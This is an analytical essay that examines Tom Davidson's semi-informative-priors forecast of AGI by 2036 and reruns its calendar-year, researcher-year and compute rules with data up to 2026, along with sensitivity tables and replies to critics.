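Hindsight may have influenced the range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Sempere suggested that people know AGI is "highly ambitious" only because decades of work have failed to produce it, in which case a low first-trial probability already reflects those failures. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative. Such a bias could easily have a larger effect than the whole updating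 step.

The number of virtual successes matters mainly for optimistic rules. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes each failure reduce the estimated chance of success by more. Under the calendar-year rule, Davidson's forecast falls from 4.2% to 3.6% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 6.4% if it is 1/100. His high estimate for researcher-years falls from 15% to 8.8%. These figures probably overstate the effect, because a forecaster who uses 0.5 would also want a higher first-trial probability. Keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years near 50% requires a first-trial probability of about 1/50 instead of 1/100, which reduces the fall to 8.9% to 8.0%. Davidson reports a similar fall in the overall central estimate, from 7.3% to 6.6%.

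A later start-time raises the forecast instead, because it excludes earlier failures, and it also affects optimistic rules more. With calendar years, starting in 2000 makes no visible difference at 1/1000 but raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12% at 1/100. For the central estimate, the same footnote gives 7.4% when both the calendar-year and researcher-year rules start in 2000, compared with 7.3% originally. The formulas give 8.1% for that case and 7.4% when only the calendar-year rule starts in 2000, so the footnote's figure may come from changing only that rule.

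### The low and high estimates

Davidson also gives a low estimate of about 1% and a high estimate of 18%. He calls both quite extreme because each combines several independent inputs that all push it in the same direction.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
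| Starting weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on "AGI impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Start-time for calendar years and researcher-years | 1956 | 1956 | 2000 |
| Annual growth of AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of largest system in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Published pr(AGI by 2036) | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| Recalculated, static weights | 1.3% | 7.6% | 19.0% |
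| Recalculated, updated weights | 1.3% | 7.4% | 17.9% |

Updating the weights has no visible effect on the low estimate. Davidson gives likelihoods of 0.94, 0.90 and 1 for its three entries, so the final weights are almost the same as the starting ones. The failures also have little effect on the forecast. Before any failures, a calendar-year rule starting at 1/1000 would have given about 1.6% for a sixteen-year period. The forecast is low because the forecaster thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

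In the high estimate, the 40% weight on compute consists of 20% on the evolutionary anchor and 10% each on the lifetime anchor and the X = 5 rule. Updating lowers the forecast by about one percentage point, more than in the central estimate, because the researcher-year rule now has a likelihood of only 0.58. The late start-time limits the drop. If failures were counted from 1956 under the calendar-year and researcher-year rules, the updated forecast would be 14%.

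The published inputs for the high estimate include two different growth rates for AI research, 16% a year in the main table and 11% for the researcher-year rule in the appendix's detailed list. That list also has 16% for the X = 5 compute rule, which doesn't use the actual growth of research, so the figure may be in the wrong row. The formulas produce a high estimate of 16.7% with 11% growth and 17.9% with 16% growth, and the second matches the published 18%.

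## Rerunning the calculation with data to 2026

The forecasts so far all assume no AGI by the end of 2020 and use no later information. Someone who followed AI closely in 2021 might have been confident that AGI was at least five years away, which the imagined forecaster could not know. Davidson suggests that such a person simply assume no AGI by 2025 instead. This lowers his central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The formulas give a slightly smaller fall, from 7.4% to 5.0%, if compute grows at a steady rate from 2020 to 2036.

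Under the calendar-year rule, the forecast probability of AGI by the end of 2036 fell from 16/379, or 4.22%, at the end of 2020 to 11/379, or 2.90%, at the end of 2025. Nearly all of the fall came from having eleven years left instead of sixteen. The number of failures also rose from 64 to 69, but with eleven years left and only 64 failures, the probability would be 11/374, or 2.94%, so the extra failures lowered it by only 0.04 percentage points. A forecast made at the end of 2026 for the sixteen years to 2042 is 4.16%, almost the same as the 4.22% for sixteen years in 2020.

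### Supposing that AGI has not arrived

To rerun the calculation to the end of 2026, we have to assume that AGI has still not arrived. Davidson didn't need to defend this assumption in 2021, when he could name being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research as tasks at which AI systems were nowhere near human performance. Writing a novel and conducting scientific research are much less safe examples now.

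His definition is also open to argument. "As well as any human" is a very demanding standard if it means the best person in every field, but "virtually any" task allows exceptions, and a collection of narrow systems would count. Under the cost condition, a system that matches an expert at ten times the expert's wage does not qualify. Many people still treat AGI as a future event. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends preparing in ways that would make sense whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

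On that assumption, the calendar-year rule has 70 failures and ten years left, and gives a forecast of 2.6%. The researcher-year rule, with growth still at 11% a year, gives 5.0%.

### A new assumption about compute

The compute rules need two new figures, the largest amount of compute used so far and the largest by 2036. Developers rarely publish compute figures for their newest systems, but we can extrapolate the current maximum from Davidson's data. He notes that spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If spending rose tenfold every two years, GPT-3's $4.6 million would become $4.6 billion by 2026. At his forecast price of compute, that would buy about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The rerun rounds this down to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $2.7 billion at his prices.

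On this assumption, the largest system in 2026 has already cost more than the $1 billion in Davidson's central estimate for 2036. His high figure of $100 billion is therefore a more natural central assumption today. At his 2036 prices, that would buy 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 650 times the assumed level for 2026. The table uses his starting weights and all his other central inputs.

| Rule | Starting weight | Failed by 2026 | Added by 2036 | Likelihood | Updated weight | pr(AGI by 2036) |
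|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 30% | 70 | 10 | 0.81 | 34% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-year | 30% | 174 | 25 | 0.63 | 26% | 5.0% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 5% | 232 | 31 | 0.56 | 4% | 5.5% |
| Lifetime anchor | 10% | 21.2 | 2.8 | 0.46 | 6% | 6.7% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 15% | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 16% | 9.8% |
| AGI impossible | 10% | – | – | 1 | 14% | 0% |

The combined forecast is 4.4%. It would be 4.5% with the weights kept at their end-of-2020 values, so updating them on six more years of evidence again makes little difference. The largest change is in the weight on the evolutionary anchor, which falls from 18% to 16%. There were few failures to count against this anchor in 2020, but compute has since risen more than three thousandfold on the assumption used here, and under this anchor each tenfold rise had a substantial chance of producing AGI.

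The forecast rises with the compute assumed for 2036 and falls with the compute already used by 2026. If the largest system in 2036 costs $1 billion instead of $100 billion, the forecast drops to 2.9%, and if it costs $1 trillion, the forecast rises to 5.1%. With the 2036 level unchanged, the forecast falls to 3.6% if developers have already used 10²⁸ FLOP, and is 5.2% if they have used 10²⁶. Under the rules, a larger system in 2026 counts only as a larger failed attempt, though most people who follow AI would probably take one as a sign that AGI is closer.

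If AGI has already arrived, the forecaster must multiply each starting weight by the probability that the rule assigned to AGI arriving between 2021 and 2026. The weight on "AGI impossible" drops to zero, the evolutionary anchor rises from 15% to 52%, and the calendar-year rule falls from 30% to 12%. Together, the rules assigned only a 4.6% probability to AGI arriving in those six years, so its arrival would be far more informative than its absence. Whether these shifts apply depends on how the forecaster reads the definition of AGI, which leaves several terms open to interpretation.

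### Researchers, human and artificial

The researcher-year forecast of 5.0% uses growth figures from before 2021, and Davidson's sources measure different things. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. OECD data show AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year over the last ten of those years. Two headcounts, of 22,400 researchers who published in 2019 and of 200,000 working worldwide, imply annual growth of 13% and 17% if the field began with ten people in 1956. Because these two rates are averages over six decades, they are fairly close even though one headcount is nine times the other, and both are weak evidence of current growth.

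Recent growth makes little difference to the forecast. If total researcher-years had grown by 20% a year since 2020 and growth returned to 11% a year from 2027, the forecast would be 4.9% instead of 5.0%. Growth over the next ten years matters far more. The forecast is 8.4% if growth is 20% a year from 2027, and 2.4% if it is 5%.

AI systems now do some of the work of developing AI, so future growth in research may not depend on the number of people. The economic model behind the rule allows AI work to count as researcher-years, because L is the labour that goes into research, whether or not it is human. Leaving out a program that does a researcher's job would understate the input.

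AI labour could raise the forecast substantially, but by less than one might expect, because each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, and even an enormous amount of research adds only a moderate number of trials. If AI labour doubles the total that the field would otherwise have reached by 2036, it adds about 16 equivalent years, and the researcher-year forecast rises from 5.0% to 8.0%. A tenfold increase in the total gives 14%, and a hundredfold increase gives 22%.

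AI systems run on compute, so a forecaster who adds their work to the researcher-year rule and their hardware to the compute rules may count the same growth twice. Davidson suggests, as future work, a single trial definition that combines labour and compute, which would at least make the overlap explicit, but he does not work out a first-trial probability for it.

The other, more serious difficulty is that converting an AI system's work into researcher-years requires judging how good it is at research, and the thought experiment excludes that kind of evidence. A forecaster who learned that programs were doing the work of a thousand researchers would have learned a great deal about how close AGI was, and it would be odd to record this only as extra trials. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord thinks that AI's contribution to its own development probably won't cause an intelligence explosion,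 in which each improvement speeds up the next without obvious limit, but that it may accelerate progress temporarily. The rule can represent a temporary acceleration as a burst of additional trials, but it can't help a forecaster decide between the two outcomes.

### What the weights cannot register

The same exclusion applies to everything AI systems can do. If they go in a few years from barely holding a conversation to settling conjectures that had been open for a century, the isolated forecaster is still told each year that there is no AGI. Unless the inputs grew differently, the weights and forecasts are the same as if the systems had not improved. AI's new role in developing its own successors also affects the forecast only through whatever it adds to the count of researchers or compute.

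Reweighting cannot account for partial successes, because it compares the rules only by the probability each gave to AGI by a given date. None of them gives a probability for what AI can do before AGI arrives, so a partial success has no likelihood under any of them. Adding rules would help only if they gave probabilities for intermediate achievements, and the forecast would then depend on judgments about which achievements lie on the way to AGI.

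Davidson deliberately leaves out this evidence and any estimate of how far the field has come. His rules also ignore the information in the field's growth. He points out that so many people probably joined AI research because earlier work had gone well, but the researcher-year rule counts their arrival only as more effort.

Davidson presents the result as a starting point. Someone who begins at 5% can then consider whether the remaining evidence should raise or lower that probability. In 2021 he thought the limits of existing systems should lower the probability for the next few years, while expert surveys and Cotra's work on compute supported higher probabilities over the coming decades. Economic trends could support either a higher or a lower probability. He says that the more someone trusts such evidence, the less they should rely on his figures.

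By Bayes' theorem, moving from 4.4% to 50% requires evidence that is about 22 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Evidence that strong would be hard to get from one benchmark result, but perhaps not from everything that has happened in AI since 2020.

Davidson also says that this kind of prior stops being useful once the date of an event has been announced, as with the release of a new iPhone. The same applies when people can measure what fraction of a project is complete, or when the project has clear precursors that would appear well before its completion. In 2021 he could reasonably say that AI offered no such measure. By his criteria, a forecaster who thinks that current systems are clear precursors of AGI has good reason to set the priors aside.

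### Objections to the trials and the weights

Many critics reject the idea that AI research is a series of independent trials with constant odds. Davidson agrees that this assumption is false, and discusses it in the report and at greater length in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. One remedy is to start counting failures later, from 1966 if AGI was out of reach for the first ten years. He admits that this only partly works, since the chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero. The models with several steps handle the early years better. When the number of remaining steps is unknown, their results come within a factor of two of the simple rule's after a few decades.

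His main reply is that a forecaster could get the same curve without trials, by spreading probability directly over the amount of effort AGI might take. That leaves the question of whether another reasonable curve would give a very different forecast. Keeping the annual chance fixed, so that the forecaster learns nothing from failures, makes little difference at 1/300, but at 1/100 it raises the forecast from 8.9% to 15%. He expects forecasts from other reasonable curves to stay within a factor of two as well, but calls the argument inconclusive.

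The argument depends on the forecaster's ignorance. A curve that singled out 2020 to 2036 as an especially likely period could differ by much more than a factor of two, but Davidson reasonably thinks nobody in 1956 had grounds for choosing such a curve. Someone who has watched AI since 2020 may have such grounds, in which case the choice of curve matters.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability would help us estimate the chances of later trials. They thought that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes likely only once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter objected that Thomas Edison found a working light-bulb filament by testing thousands of materials, which is close to a series of trials. The first replied that inventors in ancient Greece would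 have failed to make a light bulb however many of them tried, and that Edison's search was only a short part of the whole effort.

Davidson's framework has a good answer to the objection that the length of the first trial is arbitrary, because 1/300 a year can be restated as a 25% chance of success within a century, which is clear without any reference to trials. The objection about missing prerequisites is harder to answer. The evolutionary anchor allows for one missing prerequisite by counting no failures until compute reached 10²¹ FLOP, but the calendar-year and researcher-year rules treat the failures of the 1950s as evidence about the 2030s. If those early attempts had no chance of success, their failure is not evidence of how hard AGI is now.

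An academic reviewer of Davidson's report said that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster should recalculate after each one, and that a hostile government or a war could also change the odds. The reviewer also objected to using the hyper-prior to merge all the rules into one probability, because the merged figure hides how unsure the forecaster is. The reviewer would instead keep the rules separate and choose the action with the smallest worst-case weighted regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action.

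In reply, Davidson gives an example with five equally weighted views, only one of which is that AGI is near. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The average value of investing is 3/5, so a forecaster who merges the views does not invest. But the largest possible regret is 2 from not investing and 1 from investing, so a forecaster who follows the reviewer's rule invests. Davidson accepts that the choice of decision rule matters and says he began with the simplest version. He also agrees that his report probably omits considerations nobody has thought of, and should be read as one perspective among several.

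In 2023, a commenter believed that funders expected AGI much later than AI safety researchers did. The commenter suspected that funders gave Davidson's report far too much weight, even though it had failed to predict AI good enough to pass the Turing test. The commenter called this picture of funders "very crude" and offered no evidence of how they had used the report.

The criticism that Davidson's prediction failed is also partly misplaced, because he forecast AGI, not the Turing test. He says elsewhere that a different milestone would need its own first-trial probability, and warns that his methods for choosing one may be too vague to separate similar milestones. But the comment is right about a weakness in the method, since anyone who relied on these priors alone would have had no reason to revise them as AI systems learned to converse, because the rules exclude such evidence.
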